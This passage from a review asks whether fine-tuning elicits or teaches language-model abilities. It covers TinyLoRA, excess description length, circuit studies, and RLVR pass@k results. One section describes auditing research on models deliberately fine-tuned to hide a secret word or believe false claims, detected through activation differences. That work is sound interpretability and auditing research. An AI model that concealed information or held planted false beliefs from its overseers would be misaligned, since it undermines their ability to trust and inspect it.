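The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures how little a model needs beyond that. A model that has only been pretrained may need more. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra mathematical pretraining but no instruction tuning, 196 parameters recovered only 29% of the improvement, though 392 recovered 70%.

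In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) later tested TinyLoRA on a wider range of models, covering ten from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, several of them without instruction tuning. They also replaced reinforcement learning with a search that needs no gradients. The search tries a set of parameter values, counts how many problems from a random batch the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next set. With up to four parameters, it matched or beat reinforcement learning. When models always gave their most probable answer, the search passed reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 sampled solutions, compared with 101,000 for reinforcement learning, on average over the larger models. Part of that advantage arises because the search can optimise this kind of accuracy directly and reinforcement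 learning can't.

Results on Qwen models need some caution. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K and a Llama model of similar size reached 60%. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Recalling a familiar problem is a latent capability of a sort, but a base model that can do this may be unable to solve a new problem.

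### Rewards and demonstrations

The training method mattered as much as the model. With the same 13 parameters, SFT brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 83% on GSM8K, against 91% for reinforcement learning. At 120 parameters the scores were 84% and 95%. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters. (If the baseline was really 88.2%, SFT at the smallest sizes made the model worse.)

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning to how much information the model has to absorb. In SFT, it has to absorb the wording of each solution as well as how to solve the problem. In reinforcement learning, the rewards for four answers to a problem carry at most 4 bits, compared with the roughly 76 bits that Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed to store a worked problem.

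The few bits of reward are also easier to learn from. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a pleasantry, which has no effect on correctness. Training then makes pleasantries more likely about as often as it makes them less likely, and over many samples these changes cancel. If writing out the steps makes an answer more likely to be right, the changes that encourage it add up. A very small adapter can therefore learn habits that improve correctness without using any of its capacity on habits that don't affect it, although the run on GSM8K needed about 90,000 sampled answers.

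This explanation is a hypothesis that the experiment doesn't isolate. The SFT examples came from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own answers, already in its style. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on a model's own answers might behave differently. Testing this would help separate the effect of rewards from the effect of familiar wording.

A 208-bit update does at least rule out that the adapter memorised the training problems. A standard result in learning theory says that, with probability 1 − δ, an update that takes *b* bits to describe will score no more than

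√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

better on its *n* training problems than on new ones from the same source. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.10, or 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 LoRA with 3 million 16-bit parameters it comes to 47, which is useless, since no gap in accuracy can exceed 1. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adopts TinyLoRA for this reason, to get guarantees that ordinary adapters are too large to provide. Such a guarantee covers only what the adapter learned. If test problems were in the pretraining data, it can't detect them.

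### Excess description length

Parameter count is an imprecise measure of information. A parameter may use all of its 16 bits or hardly any of them, and the count also depends on how the adapter distributes its changes. Donoway and colleagues propose counting bits directly, with a quantity called excess description length (EDL).

They derive it from an imagined exchange between Alice and Bob, who have the same base model, training procedure and list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She compresses the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob, which takes −log₂ *p* bits if the model gives that answer probability *p*. Both then train on that example in exactly the same way. Alice uses the updated model to compress the second answer, and they continue until she has sent every answer. Bob ends up with the same fine-tuned model as Alice without receiving any weights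 from her.

If ℓᵢ is the loss in bits on example *i* just before the model trains on it, Alice has sent ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ bits in total. Some of this is of no lasting use. Even the finished model can't foresee everything about a new answer, such as which of two equally good wordings the writer chose, so it still needs an average of *L* bits for each new example. That average is its final test loss. Subtracting it once for every training example leaves

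EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

The sum is the part of the message that helps the model predict answers it hasn't seen.

Suppose a model trains on 100 examples and its loss falls from 2.0 bits per example to 0.2, which is also the final test loss. If the first five examples take 2.0 bits each and the other 95 take 0.2, Alice sends 10 + 19 = 29 bits. With the finished model, she would need 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits for the same number of new examples, so EDL is 9 bits. If the loss instead falls in a straight line from 2.0 to 0.2, the average is 1.1 bits per example, Alice sends 110 bits, and EDL is 90. Tests before and after training would show the same improvement in both cases, even though the first model had to learn only a tenth as much.

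### What the sum does in simple cases

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show how EDL behaves, starting with random labels. Suppose each answer is one of four letters chosen uniformly at random. A model that gives each letter equal probability has a loss of 2 bits on every example, whether from training or new, so EDL is zero however long training lasts. If the model memorises the training answers and becomes overconfident, its test loss might rise to 2.5 bits per example. EDL over 100 examples is then 200 − 250 = −50 bits, a sign that training harmed the model.

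The second toy model is hypothesis collapse, which the Welsh example illustrated with a single word worth 4 bits. Training examples after the first add nothing, so total EDL stays at 4 bits, and EDL per example falls from 4 bits with one example to 0.4 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. Donoway and colleagues treat this steady fall from the start as the signature of elicitation.

Donoway and colleagues also argue that even a yes-or-no answer can provide many bits, which is true only in a limited sense. If just one of sixteen equally likely rules predicts "yes", then seeing "yes" provides 4 bits and identifies the rule. But the answer is "no" fifteen times in sixteen, which provides less than 0.1 bits, so the average is about a third of a bit. They mistakenly write that the mutual information between the answer and the rule, which is an average of this kind, can exceed the entropy of the answer.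 However, someone who already knows the right rule can choose the most revealing example, and a person trying to elicit a known capability usually does know it.

Teaching follows a different curve in their version of the coupon collector's problem. If a task has *K* separate facts and each known fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up, the expected EDL per example after *n* random examples is

(KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

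For 500 Welsh words that save 9 bits each, this gives 0.4 bits per example after 50 examples, 2.7 after 900 and 0.9 after 5,000. The early figure is low because a model that has seen only 50 examples, nearly all of them different words, still predicts most other words just as badly. Its training losses are therefore hardly above its test loss. EDL per example rises once known words start to recur, and falls again when there is little left to learn. It peaks at about 1.8 examples per word, when the model has seen about 83% of the words.

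Rare abilities contribute little to the sum. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits, even if it is decisive for those inputs. Someone worried about a narrow but dangerous skill would have to measure EDL on examples of that skill alone.

An unfamiliar answer format can make teaching look like elicitation at first. Suppose every answer has to begin with "The answer is", and the model initially gives that phrase a low probability. Encoding the phrase takes many bits in the first few examples and almost none later, so EDL per example falls from the start, as it does in elicitation. If the model also has to learn how to find the answer, EDL per example may then rise. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer itself.

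### Experiments with real models

*Bits That Count* (2026) uses EDL to study language models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best score.

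It would be circular to call a case elicitation just because it took few bits. One of the experiments avoids this problem by controlling what the model knows. Donoway and colleagues, who summarise these experiments, describe teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in operator notation before measuring EDL on the target task. This earlier training cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the shape expected of teaching to the one expected of elicitation. In a second control, randomly permuting the answers brought EDL close to zero. The signatures appeared in Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-weight TinyStories model.

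The early multiplication training is good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge, because the researchers knew the model had the skill when they measured EDL. It is weaker evidence about abilities from pretraining, because a recently trained skill may be much easier to reach than something a model learned incidentally from a trillion tokens of text.

The experiments also measured how much information an adapter can absorb before it falls behind full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. At those rates, a rank-8 adapter for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has 65,536 parameters, could absorb about 650 to 6,500 bits when eliciting a capability, or at least 65,000 bits when teaching one.

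It seems backwards that elicitation, the easier job, has a lower limit on bits per parameter than teaching. Donoway and colleagues say that elicitation leaves little new structure to encode, but they call the theoretical basis for the limits an open question. Because the limits differ, parameter counts understate how much more information it takes to teach a skill than to elicit one. If eliciting a skill took 100 bits at 0.01 bits per parameter, it would need 10,000 parameters. Teaching a skill that took 100,000 bits at 1 bit per parameter would need 100,000 parameters. The second skill would require a thousand times as much information but only ten times as many parameters.

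Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, measured something slightly different, the amount of training data an adapter can memorise. They found that an adapter can store a couple of bits per parameter, less than full fine-tuning can, and that this figure depends more on where the parameters are in the model than on how many there are. An adapter that reaches its limit for elicitation at 0.1 bits per parameter is therefore far from full, so something other than storage space must be limiting it, perhaps the difficulty of steering a large network through a few fixed directions.

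### How training choices affect EDL

EDL depends on the training run, so the same base model can produce very different values. Donoway and colleagues prove that changing the learning rate alone can change EDL. Batch size also affects it. Suppose a single update always unlocks an ability completely, reducing the loss from 2.0 bits per example to 0.2. If the model trains on one example at a time, only the first has the higher loss, and EDL is 1.8 bits. If it trains on 50 at a time, the untrained model predicts all 50 before the first update, and EDL is 50 × 1.8 = 90 bits, the same as in the straight-line example, where the model learned gradually.

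Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence on the training procedure desirable, because some procedures extract information more efficiently than others. They advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models. That makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a learning rate that suits one model may be too low for another, which would then appear to lack an ability it was only slow to show.

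If a model's loss on new problems drops sharply after it absorbs 9 bits during fine-tuning, the base weights must have already held nearly everything it needed. Absorbing 90,000 bits doesn't show that the ability was missing, because a better procedure might have done the same job with far fewer. Similarly, finding a long program for a task doesn't rule out a shorter one.

EDL also doesn't measure how a model makes its predictions, so a model that matches surface patterns can have the same value as one that works out the answer. The definition covers only supervised examples, so it doesn't apply to TinyLoRA's best results, which came from training with rewards.

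Even a reliable EDL total would combine the bits needed to unlock what the model already knew with the bits needed to teach it something new. The model that already knew 400 of the 500 Welsh words needs 4 bits to unlock those and several hundred more to learn the rest, so the total makes the whole task look like teaching. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to measure EDL on different groups of words without knowing in advance which words belong together.

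## What fine-tuning does to a model's internal circuits

Counting bits or parameters measures how much fine-tuning changes a model. To find out what it changes, researchers compare the model's internal computations before and after training. If fine-tuning only elicits an ability, the base model should already contain most of the circuits for it, and the fine-tuned model should keep using them. If it teaches the ability instead, some of the circuits should be new.

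### How researchers find a circuit

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each input token, and each layer reads these lists and adds to them. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head's attention pattern determines which earlier tokens it reads from, and separate weights determine what it copies. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one computation.

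Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the circuit that LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, uses to track objects. Each prompt places seven objects in seven lettered boxes, such as an apple in Box F, and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing randomly among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

Their main tool was activation patching. The researchers run the model on a prompt, and again on a scrambled version with other boxes and objects. Then they repeat the first run but overwrite one component's output with its output from the scrambled run. If the model still answers "apple", that component made no difference. Path patching, the version they used, overwrites only what one component passes to another, and scores the connection by

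(p_patched − p_original) / p_original,

where p is the probability of the correct word. If patching lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is −0.75. The search starts with the heads that affect the output most directly, then finds the heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input.

This identified 90 heads in four groups. The researchers dropped those that contributed less than 1%, leaving a circuit of 72 of the model's 1,024 heads. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average, so that only the circuit's heads still responded to the prompt. The circuit scored 66%, the same as the full model, while random sets of 72 heads scored zero. The circuit's faithfulness, which is the ratio of its score to the full model's, was therefore 1.00. The model's other layers, which process each token separately, kept running during the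 test, so the 72 heads are only part of the computation.

Prakash and colleagues also identified what most of the heads do. The model mainly tracks an object by its place in the list. Some heads find the position of the right object, others carry that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group copies the object at that position into the answer. In one test, the researchers gave the model a prompt that asked about the first box and inserted the position heads' output from another prompt that asked about the third box. The model then tended to name the third object in the first prompt's list.

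Patching can also compare two models. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes ordinary patching, which contrasts two inputs in one model, from cross-model patching, which gives two models the same input and copies activations from the specialized model into the base. If the base model then scores higher, the copied activations carry some of the improvement, and the base model's remaining layers can use them. Those layers may be unable to use them if training changed how the model encodes information. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, found across thirteen pairs of models that a fine-tuned model can generally still process its base model's activations, though they caution that this doesn't prove where in the network training made its change.

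A patched model also combines two models in a way that nobody trained, and it can behave unlike either of them. When Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned version of Apertus, an open model, into the base version, one measure fell to −0.48, while the fine-tuned model scored −0.04.

### Planted abilities and thin wrappers

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they had built in, because no one can list everything a large model can do before fine-tuning. They compiled some models from a program with a tool called Tracr and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In their main experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions in pretraining were about *a*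 and 0.1% were about *b*. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about *b*.

The fine-tuning strings always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could take a shortcut by continuing to count *a* and adding one. The fine-tuned model would then compute g(f(x)), where *f* is the old ability and *g* is a small extra step that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

Several tests suggested that the models had learned one. They counted *b* well only when the test strings contained the same shortcut. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the model went back to counting *a* and got worse at counting *b*. A simple classifier could still predict the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's activations. Retraining restored the ability to count *a* in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had only ever learned to count *b*. When the original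 pretraining had included more questions about *b*, the ability came back in 100 to 1,000 steps.

Saving 1,500 of 4,500 steps is modest, and whether a wrapper formed depended on the training conditions. Removing a few neurons worked after fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. With a higher rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning changed the attention patterns of a compiled model's heads. The experiment shows only that fine-tuning can leave an old ability almost intact underneath a new behaviour.

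Jain and colleagues then tried more realistic models, which write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again, and compared them with a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists. One fine-tuned model and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the fine-tuned model reached 56% and the control 31%. After 300 steps, they reached 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, with 81% to the fine-tuned model's 75%. Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. But the early lead appeared under every fine-tuning method the researchers tried, so chance is a less likely explanation.

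These experiments tested whether an old ability survives training for something else, which is also the central question in unlearning. They don't show what happens inside a model that gets better at a task.

### A circuit that survives fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues studied a case in which fine-tuning improved a model's performance. They ran the 72-head circuit from LLaMA-7B, unchanged, inside three fine-tuned versions of that model and measured the percentage of correct answers.

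| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66 | 66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 | 0.88 |

Arithmetic training made the model much better at tracking objects in boxes, although the training data consisted of sums. This makes more sense if the training strengthened something general that the base model was already using than if it taught the model to track objects.

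The faithfulness figures slightly overstate how much the old heads explain. A circuit that scored no better inside Goat than inside LLaMA would still have a faithfulness of 0.80, because LLaMA's 66% is already 80% of Goat's 82%. The 72 old heads alone account for 7 of the 16 points Goat gained over LLaMA.

The rest requires additional heads. When the researchers searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including roughly the original set. The extra heads did the same jobs as the original ones, so the fine-tuned models solved the task the same way but used more heads to do it.

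Cross-model patching showed where the gain appeared. Copying the output of Goat's object-reading heads into LLaMA raised LLaMA's score to Goat's level, and copying the output of the heads that carry the position also raised it substantially. The object-reading heads come last in the circuit and their output already contains the answer, so the first result shows only that LLaMA can use an answer that Goat has found. The second result is stronger evidence because LLaMA's own heads still had to find the object after the patch.

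Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms, and acknowledged that they had tested a single task on three fine-tuned models.

### Amplified heads and changed connections

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) tested the same idea on indirect object identification, a task with a well-known circuit. The model reads "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" and should answer "Rebecca". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, does this partly with heads that copy names into the answer and others that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name.

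The researchers fine-tuned the model on such sentences for up to 100 passes through the data. They measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. Each extra point multiplies the odds of the right name by about 2.7. The average gap was 3.55 before training, or odds of about 35 to 1, and rose to 11.56 after three passes and 26.83 after 100.

Most of the increase came from the old circuit. Components that joined the circuit during training contributed 2.2 points of the gap, about a fifth, after three passes, and only 0.41 points after a hundred. These new components performed the same functions as existing ones. One head that had served mainly as a backup for the name-copying heads became a full name-copying head, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

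The training also strengthened attention heads that lower the correct name's score. A mechanism built from scratch for this task would presumably lack such heads, so their presence is consistent with training having amplified an existing circuit as a whole.

Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model to give the wrong name, which took the average gap from 3.55 to −11.06 in five passes. Retraining it on correct sentences restored the original mechanism and left it stronger than before. They found a similar pattern of amplification, corruption and recovery in a second task, deciding which numbers are greater than a given one.

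However, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that GPT-2 small gets about 98% of these sentences right without any fine-tuning. A study that starts with a model that can already do the task is likely to find amplification, since the model has little else to learn. Wang, Hu and colleagues instead fine-tuned three models, with 1.4, 2.7 and 6.7 billion weights, on arithmetic tasks that the base models did badly.

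Full fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18.3% to 79.2%. On number sequences, its accuracy rose from 15.7% to 91.5%. On two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, a rank-2 adapter raised it from 0.9% to 59.6%.

Wang and colleagues found circuits with a faster method that estimates the importance of every connection from gradients and keeps the top 5%. Across successive stages of training, the circuits' components stayed fairly stable, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers describe the result as a new circuit.

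Some of that difference follows from how they counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so a head could lose nine of its ten connections and still count as unchanged. But the changed connections seem to matter. When the researchers gave larger adapters to the five layers where connections had changed most, the model scored 82.7% on sums up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they gave them to five random layers and kept the total number of parameters the same. On number sequences, the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%.

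### Why both results can be true

Training can improve a model's score on a task it already solves by strengthening the circuit it uses. When a model fails nearly every time, strengthening its circuit would only make it more confident in wrong answers, so training has to change how information flows. The studies don't contradict each other, because Prakash and Chhabra chose tasks their models could already solve, while most of Wang's arithmetic tasks were ones the model nearly always failed before fine-tuning.

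Changed connections don't show that the base model lacked the ability. A transformer's layout is fixed, and every head can read from every component in earlier layers, so a "new" connection is one whose estimated importance has risen above the 5% cutoff. In that sense all fine-tuning reweights existing connections, and describing it that way means little unless we also mean that the components do the same jobs as before. Prakash, Chhabra and their colleagues tested whether they do for many of the heads in their circuits. Wang and colleagues measured which connections mattered, but did not establish what each component computes.

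The model probably solved their two-step problems partly with connections it used for the single steps. The circuit for two-step problems shared 69 of its 100 strongest connections with the combined circuits for the single steps, while the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 with the one for multiplication and division. But 51 is already a high overlap for different tasks, and fine-tuning could have created some of the shared connections.

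### Similar activations, different features

Researchers can compare a model's activations before and after training instead of tracing a circuit. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* did this for base models with 1 to 32 billion weights and their fine-tuned versions. In the largest model, the similarity between the two sets of activations stayed above 0.98 out of 1 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The weights also changed most near the output.

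In the same study, SFT changed the last layers most, but the middle layers were more useful to train for mathematics. Adapters confined to the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model reached 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for ordinary adapters across all layers. Adapters confined to the first or last fifth of the layers did worse.

High similarity can also hide a lot of change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to examine the effects of further training on Gemma 3 1B IT, which was already instruction-tuned. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as legal disclaimers or bullet points. The dictionary came from the model before the further training.

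Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of a model on four tasks. After 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to the originals, but the features had a similarity of only 0.557. For GSM8K, the figures were 0.968 and 0.708. Earlier layers changed less on both measures.

Activations can stay similar overall even when training changes their content substantially. Suppose every activation has a constant part of length 10, shared by all inputs, and a part of length 3 that carries the content. If training rotates the content part by 60 degrees, its cosine similarity to the original falls to 0.5. The similarity of the whole activation is still (100 + 4.5)/109, or about 0.96, because the constant part is much larger. The autoencoders in Chopra's study subtract a constant before looking for features. They also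 set a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold, so a small shift can switch it on or off.

The drop to 0.557 therefore shows that high raw similarity does not prove that fine-tuning left a model's representations unchanged. It is weaker evidence that the model learned something new. Chopra did not test whether the changed features caused any change in score, and a dictionary fitted to the old model may describe the new one poorly. The study also found that many changed features were unrelated to the task, but this finding is based on few cases. In an early layer after GSM8K training, 5 of the 10 features it classified were unrelated to mathematics.

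In some cases, a small part of the change in activations accounts for most of the improvement. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports patching experiments on a base model that scored 36.3%. Copying in the fine-tuned model's activations along one set of coordinates, which describe periodic patterns, raised the score only to 37.3%. Copying them along a small set of directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. With 16 directions at a single layer, the patched model reached 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The base model's later layers could evidently use what the fine-tuned model had computed, but the experiment doesn't show how much the fine-tuned model had to learn to compute it.

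### Traces that fine-tuning leaves behind

Some of the changes that fine-tuning makes to activations are not part of the ability it was meant to improve. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned, each for one narrow purpose, such as treating false claims about baking as true or hiding a secret word. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights, and in most comparisons the starting model was already instruction-tuned.

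The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text like its training data. With the average added, the model fine-tuned on baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting to explain how to bake a cake.

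They then gave the differences to an AI agent that knew nothing about the training. The agent could ask each pair of models up to five questions, and it identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of them. An agent that was allowed fifty questions but wasn't given the differences did so for 39%. Even with the differences, the agent got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

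Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting, since a model trained only on texts about baking can lower its loss by favoring baking-related text on every input. In two of three models, removing this bias made predictions worse on the training texts but better on ordinary ones. Mixing in a tenth as much ordinary text reduced the traces considerably, and broad chat training left few or none.

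Part of the difference between a base model and its narrowly fine-tuned version may be a constant bias towards the training topic, which neither amplifies a useful circuit nor builds one. Researchers studying how an ability changed have to separate that change from this bias.

### How far reweighting has support

The widest test of reweighting across model families concerns an unwanted behavior rather than a skill. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models that drop a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion weights, resetting eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The base models had the relevant heads too, and most of these models followed hints in plain text. They seemed not to follow hints in the chat format, mainly because they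 rarely gave a correct answer there that a hint could change.

A LoRA adapter trained on about 200 general assistant conversations made a base model follow hints in chat as often as its official SFT version did. None of those conversations contained such hints, and the SFT version had trained on 939,000 examples. When Gupta and colleagues copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into an instruction-tuned model, the tuned model's behaviour hardly changed. Training had apparently changed when the model used the heads, rather than the heads' own weights.

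They also compared successive stages of post-training in two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion weights. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between two stages moved 61% to 73% of the difference in how strongly a suggested answer affected the model. One of the two models failed a control test they had set in advance, because some random sets of layers worked as well. Those sets included a layer with an important attention head from the same circuit, and new random sets without that layer had little effect.

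Evidence from models trained to reason is more mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made activity along internal connections stronger and more varied during mathematical problem-solving. The stronger activity is consistent with amplification, but the greater variety could mean that the models use their circuits in new ways. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that post-training for complex reasoning produces new specialized attention heads. SFT added them steadily, while reinforcement learning added relatively few and removed those that didn't improve the reward. A head, like a connection, can look new because its role has grown past a threshold, so these results don't show whether the underlying ability is new.

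There is good evidence that fine-tuning reweights existing circuits when the base model already performs a short, well-defined task much better than chance. The evidence is strongest for name identification in GPT-2 small, object tracking in LLaMA-7B, and hint-following in several models of up to about 9 billion weights. Even in these cases, training also adds attention heads to the circuit. When models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights are trained on arithmetic they mostly got wrong before, many connections change, and nobody has shown whether training builds a new method from existing parts or exposes one the model already had.

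The evidence is thinner for larger models. In a 14-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues found hint-following spread over more heads than in the smaller ones. They also compared two training stages of a 70-billion-parameter model, but the later stage had changed the weights so little that they had no difference in behaviour to explain. If a larger model spreads an ability over hundreds of heads, a search for a small circuit may miss much of it. Researchers then couldn't tell from that search whether fine-tuning kept the old mechanism or replaced it.

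## Whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning or brings it out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can only reward answers the model itself has produced, but this doesn't necessarily limit the model to what it could already do. Training runs for hundreds of steps, and an answer that was rare at first may become common and then lead to answers the original model would practically never write. Circuit studies can't yet follow this process in large models, so most of the evidence comes from comparing what models write before and after training.

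### Giving the base model more attempts

A score called pass@k measures the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Researchers usually sample *n* answers to each problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the *c* correct ones. They then estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. With 2 correct answers among 8, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%.

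Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and the trained model always solves the first and never the second. The trained model scores 50% at every *k*. The base model scores 2% at k = 1, overtakes the trained model at k = 35 and reaches 99% at k = 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama with 8 billion) with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The trained models led at *k* = 1, but the base models passed them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

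They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

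Most of the accuracy gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The base model does not always overtake the trained one, though. When Yue and colleagues tried six RLVR algorithms on this task, the models trained with three of them finished level with the base model or slightly above it at k = 256 on new problems.

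Individual problems show the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RLVR-trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given many attempts can find the right one by luck. Random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the answer to a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 problems that looked easy to guess and read the successful answers to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had found valid reasoning for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. The same crossing appeared on programming problems, where a model can hardly pass every test by guessing.

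Even a printed example can be hard to judge. In one base-model answer that Yue and colleagues present as correct, the model has to find how many of 900 residents own all four items on a list. After two failed attempts, it writes down the right formula but makes two arithmetic mistakes. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it calculates 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel, giving the right answer, 73. This may be luck, or the model may have seen the answer during pretraining.

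Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity was about as low on the trained model's answers as on the likelier of its own. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model's output distribution. Perplexity is a weak test of that claim because it averages over tokens. In a 600-token answer, a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base model raises the perplexity by only about 1.5%, but makes the base model 10,000 times less likely to write the answer.

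Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every *k* that Yue and colleagues tested. This fits the idea that the teacher's solutions supply reasoning the student would not have produced, whereas RLVR trains only on solutions the student generates.

### Sharpening the base model's own choices

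If RLVR mostly makes likely answers more likely, a better sampling method might do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with a method called power sampling. It tries to draw answers in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability that the base model writes the whole answer *x*, and α = 4. An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

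Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose an answer can start with token *a*, which has one continuation, or token *b*, which has two. The answer that starts with *a* has a probability of 40%, and the two that start with *b* have 30% each. At a temperature of 0.25, the first token is weighted by 0.4⁴ for *a* and 0.6⁴ for *b*, so the model starts with *b* 84% of the time. Power sampling with the corresponding exponent of 4 uses weights of 0.4⁴ and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so the model starts with *a* 61% of the time. Power sampling thus favours a token that leads to one likely answer over a token that leads to several less likely ones.

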